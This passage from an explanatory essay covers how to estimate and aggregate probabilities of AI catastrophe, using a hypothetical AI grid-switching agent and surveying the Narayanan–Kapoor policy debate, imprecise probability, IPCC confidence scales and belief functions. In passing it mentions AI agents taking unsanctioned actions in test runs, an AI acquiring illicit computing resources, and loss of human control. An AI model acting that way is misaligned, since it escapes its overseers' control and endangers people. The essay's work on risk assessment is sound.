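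This solves a problem with the Australian form, where an officer could combine the severity of a small accident with the likelihood of a large one. An expert can put 70 points on minor harm and 2 on catastrophe without having to choose which one to rate.

The levels still leave room for interpretation. MIT FutureTech defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths or an existential threat, or as damage of comparable size in any of nine other categories, such as privacy or democratic norms. Experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the highest level that applied. A blackout that killed 80 people would count as "substantial" by its death toll. It would remain "substantial" if the expert considered it a widespread disruption, but would be "severe" if she considered it a regional collapse of infrastructure. The financial definitions also have a gap, because "severe" stops at $10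 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

MIT FutureTech's heatmap shows the experts' average for each risk and level, but an average can hide disagreement. An average of 5 points for catastrophe could mean that every expert gave it 5, or that nine in ten gave it 0 and the rest gave it 50. Experts who answer in whole points also cannot express a 1 in 1,000 chance. They have to choose between 0 and 1 point, which is ten times too high.

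### Five estimates for the grid case

The choice of average matters even more for the operator, which can enter only one number. Suppose five experts go through the IDEA protocol and finish with annual blackout probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The operator could enter their mean, their median or their geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product. The last two columns show how each average would change if one expert had given a more extreme answer.

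| Rule | Result | If the highest estimate were 40% | If the lowest were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.28% |

If a blackout would kill 1,000 people, the operator would expect 49 deaths a year using the mean and 10 using the median. On the Australian pilot form, all three results fall in the "rare" band, which ends at 5%. But if the most worried expert had said 21% instead of 20%, the mean would have moved into the "unlikely" band and raised the rating of a severe risk from medium to high. The median would have stayed the same even if that expert had said 90%.

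Each rule suits a different view of why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and the operator has no idea which, the mean is the correct probability of a blackout, because each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right. If all five are roughly estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some factor, the geometric mean is better. Its serious weakness is that a single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts think. The median limits the effect of a careless extreme answer, but it also limits the effect of an extreme answer from an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

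Many forecasters use a variant that averages odds instead of probabilities. They convert each estimate to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, then take the geometric mean of the odds and convert it back to a probability. This gives 1.2% for the grid case. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, used this method to estimate the chance that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. Six members gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the group published 9.7%. The median of their answers is 13% and the arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

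For a harm as serious as the blackout, the mean seems the safest of these rules, because a competent engineer's 20% estimate should affect the result, and the median would largely ignore it. Whichever rule the operator uses, it should choose it before seeing the estimates. Otherwise, a manager who wants the project approved can pick the lowest result and defend it with a respectable argument. The operator should also attach all five estimates to the form. A reviewer's best next step is probably to ask the fifth expert why she said 20%.

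### Who sits on the panel

No rule for combining estimates can correct for a panel that leaves out a point of view. If the operator had not invited the fifth expert, the mean would have been 1.1% instead of 4.9%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI researchers least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may go and learn the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The persuasion tournament had a similar difficulty, because 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI.

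An organiser can write down the criteria for expertise before approaching anyone, recruit from several professions, and report each group's results separately. For the grid case, the organiser might recruit an engineer from the operator, another from the AI supplier, an outside security researcher, a former regulator and someone who has investigated blackouts. The supplier's engineer knows the agent best but also has the most to lose from a high estimate.

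### Anchoring and wording

People's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. A risk manager who opens a meeting with "the supplier thinks it's about one in a million" pulls her panel's estimates toward that number in the same way. IDEA reduces this effect by collecting each expert's private estimate before they see anyone else's, and by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. It can't remove the influence of a number that all the experts already knew, such as a figure from a famous paper.

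The format of the answer can matter more than anything in the question. In a public survey connected with the persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered with odds of 1 in some number. Most people have little feeling for probabilities far below 1%, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 5% or 1% because no smaller number seems natural. Specialists should do better, but an organiser can check by asking them for the same probability in both formats and returning any answers that don't match.

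*Thousands of AI Authors* reports a median answer of 5% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different respondents answered the two versions, and mentioning a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The operator can expect a higher figure for "blackout caused by a hijacked agent" than for "blackout caused by the agent", and should ask the same experts for both the total probability and the probability of each cause, so that the experts notice when the causes don't add up to the total.

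Experts can also appear to disagree about risk when they are interpreting the question differently. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it did, and a 20% chance if it didn't. The combined estimate, 40%, was the highest of the six and counted wars fought with AI. Another comment on the same question expressed doubt about whether AI-caused wars should count. The discussion stage of IDEA is partly meant to catch such differences, because experts who see a large gap between their estimates usually start by asking each other how they interpreted the question.

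### When experts share their sources

Agreement among experts can be much stronger or much weaker evidence than it seems, depending on where their information comes from. Suppose five engineers would each have put the blackout risk at 5% before examining the agent, and each now puts it at 1%. If they all read the same test report, they share one piece of reassuring evidence, and the combined estimate should stay at 1%. If each ran an independent test and saw only its result, the combined estimate should be far lower. Each test cuts the odds of a blackout from 1:19 to 1:99, and applying that reduction five times brings the probability down from 5% to about 1 in 73,000.

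Most panels are much nearer to the first case. One comment behind Samotsvety's AI estimates cites a 5% figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for AI killing a tenth of humanity. Averaging Samotsvety's result with Metaculus's would therefore count some opinions twice. The usual remedy is to have experts list the evidence behind each estimate so the facilitator can count the separate sources. Five engineers who rely on the same test report from a supplier should count as roughly one source, and the operator would learn more from a sixth person who had tested the agent herself.

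The European Commission has set up a taskforce of AI companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its third meeting dealt partly with forecasting when AI systems might reach capability levels that could pose systemic risks. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an overall industry view.

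Such a forecast would cover only the arrival of capabilities, and somebody would still have to estimate how likely they are to lead to harm. Pooling could still help because each company knows its own unpublished results. But the companies also read the same public research and may all have commercial reasons to play down the risk, in which case averaging their forecasts would preserve the bias. If only one company expected a dangerous capability next year, an industry average would also hide that forecast unless the taskforce published the range too.

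CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed how information about released models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and risk assessment. If companies recorded their forecasts before release, the AI Office could score them against this information, and would eventually have data on how well calibrated the forecasters are.

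## The dispute over using such probabilities in policy

A well-run panel tells the grid operator what its experts believe. Whether anyone should act on those beliefs is a separate question, and it matters most when a government uses experts' probabilities to restrict what other people may build. The best-known argument against doing so is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It has five premises:

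1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgment.
2. Human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class.
3. Nobody has a theory good enough to derive the probability.
4. That leaves judgment, and nobody can check how good forecasters are at such questions.
5. A state that imposes costs on people must be able to justify those costs to the public.

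Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these probabilities should not inform public policy. They do not object to forecasting as academic research, and accept that it may help private decision makers. The operator could therefore use its panel's estimate when deciding whether to install the agent, but a government would need more than an estimate of extinction risk to justify restricting AI development.

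### Past cases and theory

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Car insurers who start from different sets of past accidents might get estimates that differ by 20%. A forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could choose among failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency conversions as a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

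AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) responds that the world has had one nuclear conflict in 80 years, yet no reasonable forecaster would rely on that base rate alone. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, concedes that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war but sees no sharp difference between the two.

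If the difference is one of degree, the important question is how far estimates can diverge before a particular decision changes. A difference by a factor of 2.5 will rarely change a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor found that estimates from the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters in the persuasion tournament differed by a factor of at least 100, and a gap that large could change almost any policy.

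Their third premise makes one exception, for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption depends on a doubtful estimate of the brain's computation, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control.

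Even the asteroid estimate is incomplete, because scientists can estimate the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid striking Earth but not the chance that people would deflect it, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that an overestimate can lead to precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. They therefore assume, unless a source says otherwise, that efforts to reduce the risk continue at about their present level.

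Asteroid forecasts can use "nobody does anything" as a clear baseline, but AI forecasts can't, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 5% has assumed some amount of safety work, and a policymaker who doesn't know how much can't tell what a new rule would add. This seems like a more serious problem for policy than the missing theory, and forecasters could reduce it by giving separate estimates with and without the rule.

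### Whether anyone can check the forecasters

A forecaster who has neither frequencies nor a theory to support her probabilities can still cite her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record is unlikely to show whether she overstates small risks. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, while G never reports less than 1%, so she overstates every smaller risk. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For a 95% chance that F gets the better score, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

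Those figures depend heavily on the set-up, in which only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and luck on the other ninety-nine obscures the difference between the forecasters. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores on those ninety-nine would be identical and cancel out. Roughly 1,000 questions with true probabilities below 1% would then be enough under either rule. But the number grows as the probabilities shrink, and it would take about a million questions to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 100,000.

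A long record also helps only if the skill carries over to the new question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record would not convince anyone. A good record on AI questions is more relevant to AI catastrophe than an election record is to aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, where people can measure skill, but they warn about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, on a question that defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

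They also suspect that estimates of extinction run too high. People who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better by leaning towards the top of her range. titotal describes a related "humility bias". In titotal's example, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption within 50 years, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes 5% about 700 times too high.

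Some biases make estimates too low. titotal lists the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present, and forecasters in the persuasion tournament did underestimate AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set possible underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political principle, not evidence that the estimates are too high, so this part of their case depends on the fifth premise.

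### Who owes the public a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a government would have to explain to them why a speculative future risk justified it.

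AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard evenly. They count the erosion of social trust among AI's real risks, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

Another objection is that unreliable estimates undermine confidence in safety as much as confidence in danger, so a figure below 1 in 10,000 is as hard to defend as 5%. Yet the 2024 essay also claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know without some view of how large the risk is. A citizen who thinks AI might kill her could also complain that the state is exposing her to danger because of a belief she reasonably rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs more justification for coercing people than for failing to protect them. Many people accept that principle, but it would settle the matter without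 the argument about forecasting.

AI Futures Project compares the dispute to one that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others trusted base rates and thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, though they couldn't say exactly why. The first group was right, but one case can't show that extrapolation is usually more accurate than base rates, and AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a possible counterexample. The organization asks only that policymakers use the best judgment available and not treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

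In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. They contrasted it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent, since a nuclear war also either will or won't happen. That seems to dismiss the distinction too quickly, because an engineer might find a flaw in an AI system today, while nobody can inspect the decisions that would lead to a war in 2032. But calling a risk speculative doesn't determine what a government should do in the meantime, and astronomers were right to watch YR4 closely while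 the chance of impact was about 2%.

### Declining to give a number

Forecasters reply that everyone in this debate already makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims easier to correct. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the country for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times her overall estimate. A colleague could quickly point this out, but the problem would have been hard to spot if she had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

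Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such numbers communicate well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Her remark shows that the same number can mean very different things to different people, but they noticed the disagreement only because she gave a number.

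Critics also distrust what governments might do with the numbers, because a guess of 1%, based on almost no evidence, would have enormous consequences. In cost-benefit analysis, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify halting AI development. If analysts also count everyone who might otherwise be born, even a tiny probability outweighs every other concern.

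Even without a probability, the operator still has to decide whether to use the switching agent. Suppose the agent would save the operator $2 million a year and a deadly blackout would cost $2 billion. If the operator compares expected costs and turns the agent on, it is acting as though the yearly chance of a blackout is below 1 in 1,000, even if it left the likelihood field blank.

An implied limit is much weaker than an estimate, since it fits a risk of 1 in 2,000 as well as one of 1 in 2 billion. The operator's decision also implies no limit if it was made on some other basis, such as a law requiring the agent, or if nobody thought about blackouts. So a decision maker who weighs costs can decline to state a probability, but still has to judge whether it is above or below the point at which the decision would change.

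Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for measures that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Restricting AI development isn't such a measure, because it could be worthwhile if the risk is 10% and absurd if it is 1 in 10 million. A government that weighs the risk therefore makes a judgment about its probability whether it rejects restrictions or imposes them.

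### When evidence cannot bring estimates together

A 2026 forum essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that the problem would remain even for perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power. It defines a probability as canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, would all arrive at about the same figure. The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

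posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose one astronomer gives a newly discovered asteroid a 50% chance of hitting Earth and another gives it 1%. Neither has seen such an impact, but they accept the same laws of motion and so agree on what their telescopes should show if the asteroid will hit and if it will miss. Strong enough evidence will therefore bring them to practical agreement in either case. If the next measurements are a million times more probable on a collision course than on a miss, their estimates rise to 99.9999% and 99.99%. If the measurements are a million times more probable on a miss, both estimates fall to 1 in a million or less.

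Suppose two people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. A year passes in which AI improves and no catastrophe happens. Both expected this, the first because she thinks the dangerous systems are still to come and the second because he thinks they will never come. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so neither person's estimate changes.

Some evidence could move their estimates further apart. If a new model finds a large number of unknown software vulnerabilities, she may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than the means to control them, while he expects the news to prompt regulators to act in time. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 and he divides his by 1.5, their estimates become 27% and 0.07%, and the ratio between them grows from 200 to about 400. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) similarly observes that contradictory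 worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

If evidence can't settle the matter, the conclusion depends on the starting estimates, which the essay traces to the concepts each person finds natural. It treats a framework as a programming language and gives a hypothesis less weight the longer the program needed to state it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a doom scenario that is ten bits shorter in one language than in another can start with about 1,000 times as much weight in the first. The length of a translation between the two languages limits this gap, so not every number is equally defensible.

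The event can also be hard to define. Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no one can prove from a finite stretch of history that a loss is permanent. Any workable test will misclassify some futures, and two modellers who use different tests will be estimating the chances of different events. The grid case avoids this difficulty because coroners can count the deaths.

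The mathematics is about ideal reasoners, and the conclusion depends on an assumption that the mathematics doesn't establish, that the rival views predict the existing evidence equally well. This assumption is reasonable for the bare fact that no catastrophe has happened, but less convincing for detailed evidence. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which should have surprised people who expected AI agents to stay within their instructions more than people who didn't. Arguments about AI risk also rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, many of which people can check.

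The essay proposes that opponents agree in advance on events that must precede a catastrophe, and on whether each event would raise or lower their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Such events may be hard to find, as the skeptics and concerned participants learned in the 2023 follow-up study.

The grid case falls between the asteroid and the AI catastrophe. Engineers share a physical model of how faults spread through a network, so more data would bring their estimates of that step together, but they have no shared model of when an AI agent will issue a dangerous command. The probability of a blackout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so two engineers who differ by a factor of 50 about the agent and agree on everything else will also differ by a factor of 50 about the blackout.

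### Prediction, ranking and coordination

How much these objections matter depends on what the number is for. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses, which need different amounts of accuracy.

| Use | What the number has to get right | Example from the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The size of the risk | Comparing the agent's savings with the expected losses |
| Ranking | Which of two risks is more probable | Choosing whether to inspect the agent or the old transformers first |
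| Coordination | A value or limit that everyone can accept for now | Planning emergency supplies for a risk of "at most 1% a year" |

Extinction from AI cannot be predicted, because it has no reference class, there is no theory to predict it from, and forecasters' skill at predicting it cannot be verified. A cost-benefit analysis is of little use if its result depends on which expert supplied the probability. The non-canonical argument leads to the same conclusion, since the result would depend on the modeller's framework.

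A ranking of risks can be correct even when the estimates behind it are far off. Rowe and Beard give, as an example of a quantified estimate, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an extinction-level asteroid impact, or about 1 in 130,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was roughly 500 times higher, so AI would still rank above asteroids even if they had overestimated it a hundredfold. But in a survey that titotal cites, members of the public who answered in odds put AI extinction by 2100 at 1 in 30 million, which would reverse the order. An error that inflates every risk equally doesn't change the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher or a forecaster is a more serious problem for ranking, because it suggests that AI estimates in particular are inflated.

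These probabilities are hardest to criticize when they are used for coordination, because the parties only need to agree on a working figure, even if the evidence doesn't determine one. The demand for public justification is also weak while the figure only directs research or attention. It applies once somebody uses the figure to restrict others, and Rowe and Beard warn that people easily reuse figures for purposes they weren't made for. Analysts may produce an extinction probability to set a discount rate, or campaigners may choose one to raise awareness, and others may then use it to allocate resources without checking whether it suits that purpose. A government that banned a technology based on such a working figure would deserve most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism.

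### Later revisions and common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection to AI risk probabilities in 2025, and have since specified more clearly what governments may do without such estimates. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for stronger justification when a measure responds to harms that haven't happened, burdens people who would not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing of models before release fairly mild, and a licensing system that controls which models companies may release much more demanding.

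They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and want governments to strengthen defences in places such as hospitals and power grids. They expect restrictions on access to gain only a few months, because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Their test for precaution still requires somebody to decide whether a particular danger justifies a particular restriction, which seems hard to do without considering how likely the danger is.

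The two sides agree on more than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning. Defenders of forecasting say policymakers should care less about the exact probability of doom than about the warning signs forecasters identify. AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", since both groups want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation.

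*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement from the two camps, forecast that AI systems would remain unsuitable for high-assurance settings, where failures are unacceptable, until at least 2029. Power-network switching is such a setting, so on that forecast both camps would have had reason to advise the grid operator against giving the agent control of its breakers, even though they disagreed about the probability of extinction.

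## Ranges, confidence ratings and belief functions in place of one number

Much of the distrust of AI risk probabilities arises because a single figure leaves out information, such as whether the expert who gave it spent a year testing the switching agent or guessed. To show the difference, an assessor can give a range, put a confidence rating next to the likelihood, or report the evidence for the harm separately from the evidence against it.

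### Ranges and sets of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians study probability ranges under the name "imprecise probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each hold one precise set of probabilities. The person's range for an event runs from the lowest member's probability to the highest, and each member updates on new evidence by the usual rules. In the grid case, the operator's five experts can serve as the committee. Their final estimates ran from 0.1% to 20% a year, and the operator could enter that range instead of an average.

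Averaging a range of probabilities into one number hides the difference between known and unknown odds, as a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. The choices make sense for someone who puts the probability of red at exactly 1/3 and of blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and who prefers known odds to unknown ones.

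The standard objection to a range is that it can fail to settle a decision. In the earlier example, the agent saves $2 million a year and a blackout costs $2 billion, so the agent is worth having only if the yearly chance of a blackout is below 1 in 1,000. The engineers' causal model gave a range from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 32. The expected loss is therefore between about $600 and $62.5 million a year, and some committee members would switch the agent on while others would refuse.

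Defenders reply that this accurately describes someone who doesn't know enough to choose. It also differs from indifference. Adding a dollar to one of two options settles the choice for a person who is indifferent between them, but a person who can't compare them will still be undecided.

A range leaves a decision unsettled only if it contains the break-even point. The panel's lowest estimate, 0.1%, is the break-even point, so none of the five experts expects the agent to save more than it risks. An operator that trusted the panel could reject the agent without working out which expert was right. If the operator trusted the causal model instead, the 3,000 test commands would lower the top of the range to about 1 in 16,000. The expected loss would then be at most $125,000 a year, so the agent would be worth having.

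Probability ranges cause more trouble when choices come in a series. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. A person whose probability range for heads is 0 to 100% can't rank either bet against refusing it, since its expected value runs from −$10 to $15. She therefore seems free to refuse both, one after the other, and give up a sure $5.

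Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities. Chandler replied that at least one version of the imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, and that Elga had given no good reason to insist on the stronger form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of decision rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets, although that rule gives odd results in other problems. An organisation that enters ranges must therefore also choose a rule for acting on them.

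### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White raised this objection with a puzzle about a painted coin, and a lamp in the operator's control room could pose the same problem. Suppose a breaker is equally likely to be open or closed. A lamp shows its position, but nobody knows whether the electrician wired it to light when the breaker is open or when it is closed.

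When the lamp is lit, a committee member who was 90% sure that "lit" means open gives a 90% probability that the breaker is open, and a member who was 90% sure of the opposite gives 10%. If the committee includes every possible opinion about the wiring, its range for "open" widens from exactly 50% to 0–100%. An unlit lamp would have the same effect, so the operator knows before looking that seeing the lamp will replace a precise probability with complete uncertainty.

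Each committee member has reasoned correctly, though the result is strange. The lamp is uninformative only if a member thinks the two kinds of wiring are equally likely, and the committee has no grounds for assuming that. The operator's position also depends on whether the lamp is lit, because an engineer who later traced the wires would reach opposite conclusions about the breaker in the two cases. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories than previously recognised allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. Dilation is therefore a poor reason to reject ranges in particular.

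With precise probabilities, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Dilation weakens that guarantee, and a manager who sees the range widen after a test may also decide to stop testing.

The opposite problem, belief inertia, affects an assessor who tries to be as modest as possible by starting with a range of 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, and the probabilities in between always fill the whole gap, so the range stays at 0 to 100% after any amount of ordinary evidence. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and pointed out that a slightly narrower starting range can give reasonable results. For example, if the engineers' probabilities that the agent has a hidden flaw run from 1% to 99%, and a test gives a result that is 100 times more probable if there is no flaw, the range falls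 to between about 0.01% and 50%.

The operator can treat its 20 clean years in a similar way. It could use every beta prior worth two imaginary years of experience, instead of choosing between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors. The mean estimates would then run from 0 to 2/22, or 9.1% a year, a range that includes Laplace's 4.5% and Jeffreys' 2.4%. But somebody still has to choose the number of imaginary years, and choosing ten would raise the upper end to 33%.

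### A confidence rating beside the likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both scales. On the likelihood scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and expresses the author team's judgment of whether a finding is valid. It rises with the quality and consistency of the evidence (rated limited, medium or robust) and with the degree of agreement (rated low, medium or high). It is not meant to be read as a probability.

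Suppose two risks on the operator's form are both marked "unlikely", and each is estimated at 20% a year. The first is a storm outage on one line. In 1,000 years of combined records from similar lines, storms caused outages in 200. The second is a local outage caused by the agent. An engineer put its probability at 20% and said her judgment was worth about five years of data.

| | Storm outage | Outage caused by the agent |
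|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Estimate | 20% a year | 20% a year |
| Basis | 200 outages in 1,000 years of records | Judgment worth 1 outage in 5 years |
| Confidence | High | Low |
| Estimate after one more year, with an outage | 20.1% | 33% |

A single bad year hardly changes the estimate for storms, but it moves the estimate for the agent to the edge of the next band, "about as likely as not". A manager who saw only that both were rated "unlikely" would have no reason to expect this difference. With the confidence ratings, she would know which estimate to revisit first and where a month of testing might change her mind.

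Mastrandrea and colleagues are stricter than this example. They want authors to state a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and authors may then omit the confidence level. If the processes behind a finding are poorly known, authors should assign neither a likelihood nor a confidence level, but describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", and explain the factors that govern the outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Unlike the Australian form, an assessment form with these rules would let the risk manager admit that she has no likelihood to give.

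Another of their instructions is that authors should consider rating two findings separately when one depends on the other. In the grid case, the operator might be confident about how a fault would spread after a dangerous command but have very little idea how often the agent would issue one. A single rating for the whole sequence would hide how well the operator understands the network.

The scheme has weaknesses for catastrophic harms. Its lowest band covers everything up to 1%, so a 1 in 200 risk and a 1 in 2 billion risk get the same label. Mastrandrea and colleagues do prefer a numerical range where the evidence allows one. They also cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on how bad the consequences seem. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes that critics found the scales were used inconsistently in the Fifth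 Assessment Report and the distinctions between them were unclear.

The scheme also includes no rule for how a manager should respond to low confidence. She might discount an "unlikely, low confidence" blackout because the estimate is poor, or worry more because the true probability could be much higher. For a severe harm, worrying more seems better, because an underestimate could do far more damage than an overestimate.

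### Belief and plausibility

Belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, let an assessor assign a separate number to ignorance. Arthur Dempster laid the foundations in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in a 1976 book. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using belief functions to assess AI risk. Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group that published the brief in May.

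Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. The other three could be anything. He asks three questions about the next roll:

- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** You know of one star on six faces, so your belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- **How far does the evidence leave a star possible?** Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
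- **What is the probability of a star?** One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable answer is 1/3, or about 33%.

In the formal theory, an analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes. The die has a weight of 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank", which is the unknown part. Belief in an outcome is the total weight on sets that guarantee it. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so the star's plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. Lohn writes these weights as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. If the star stands for catastrophe, the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

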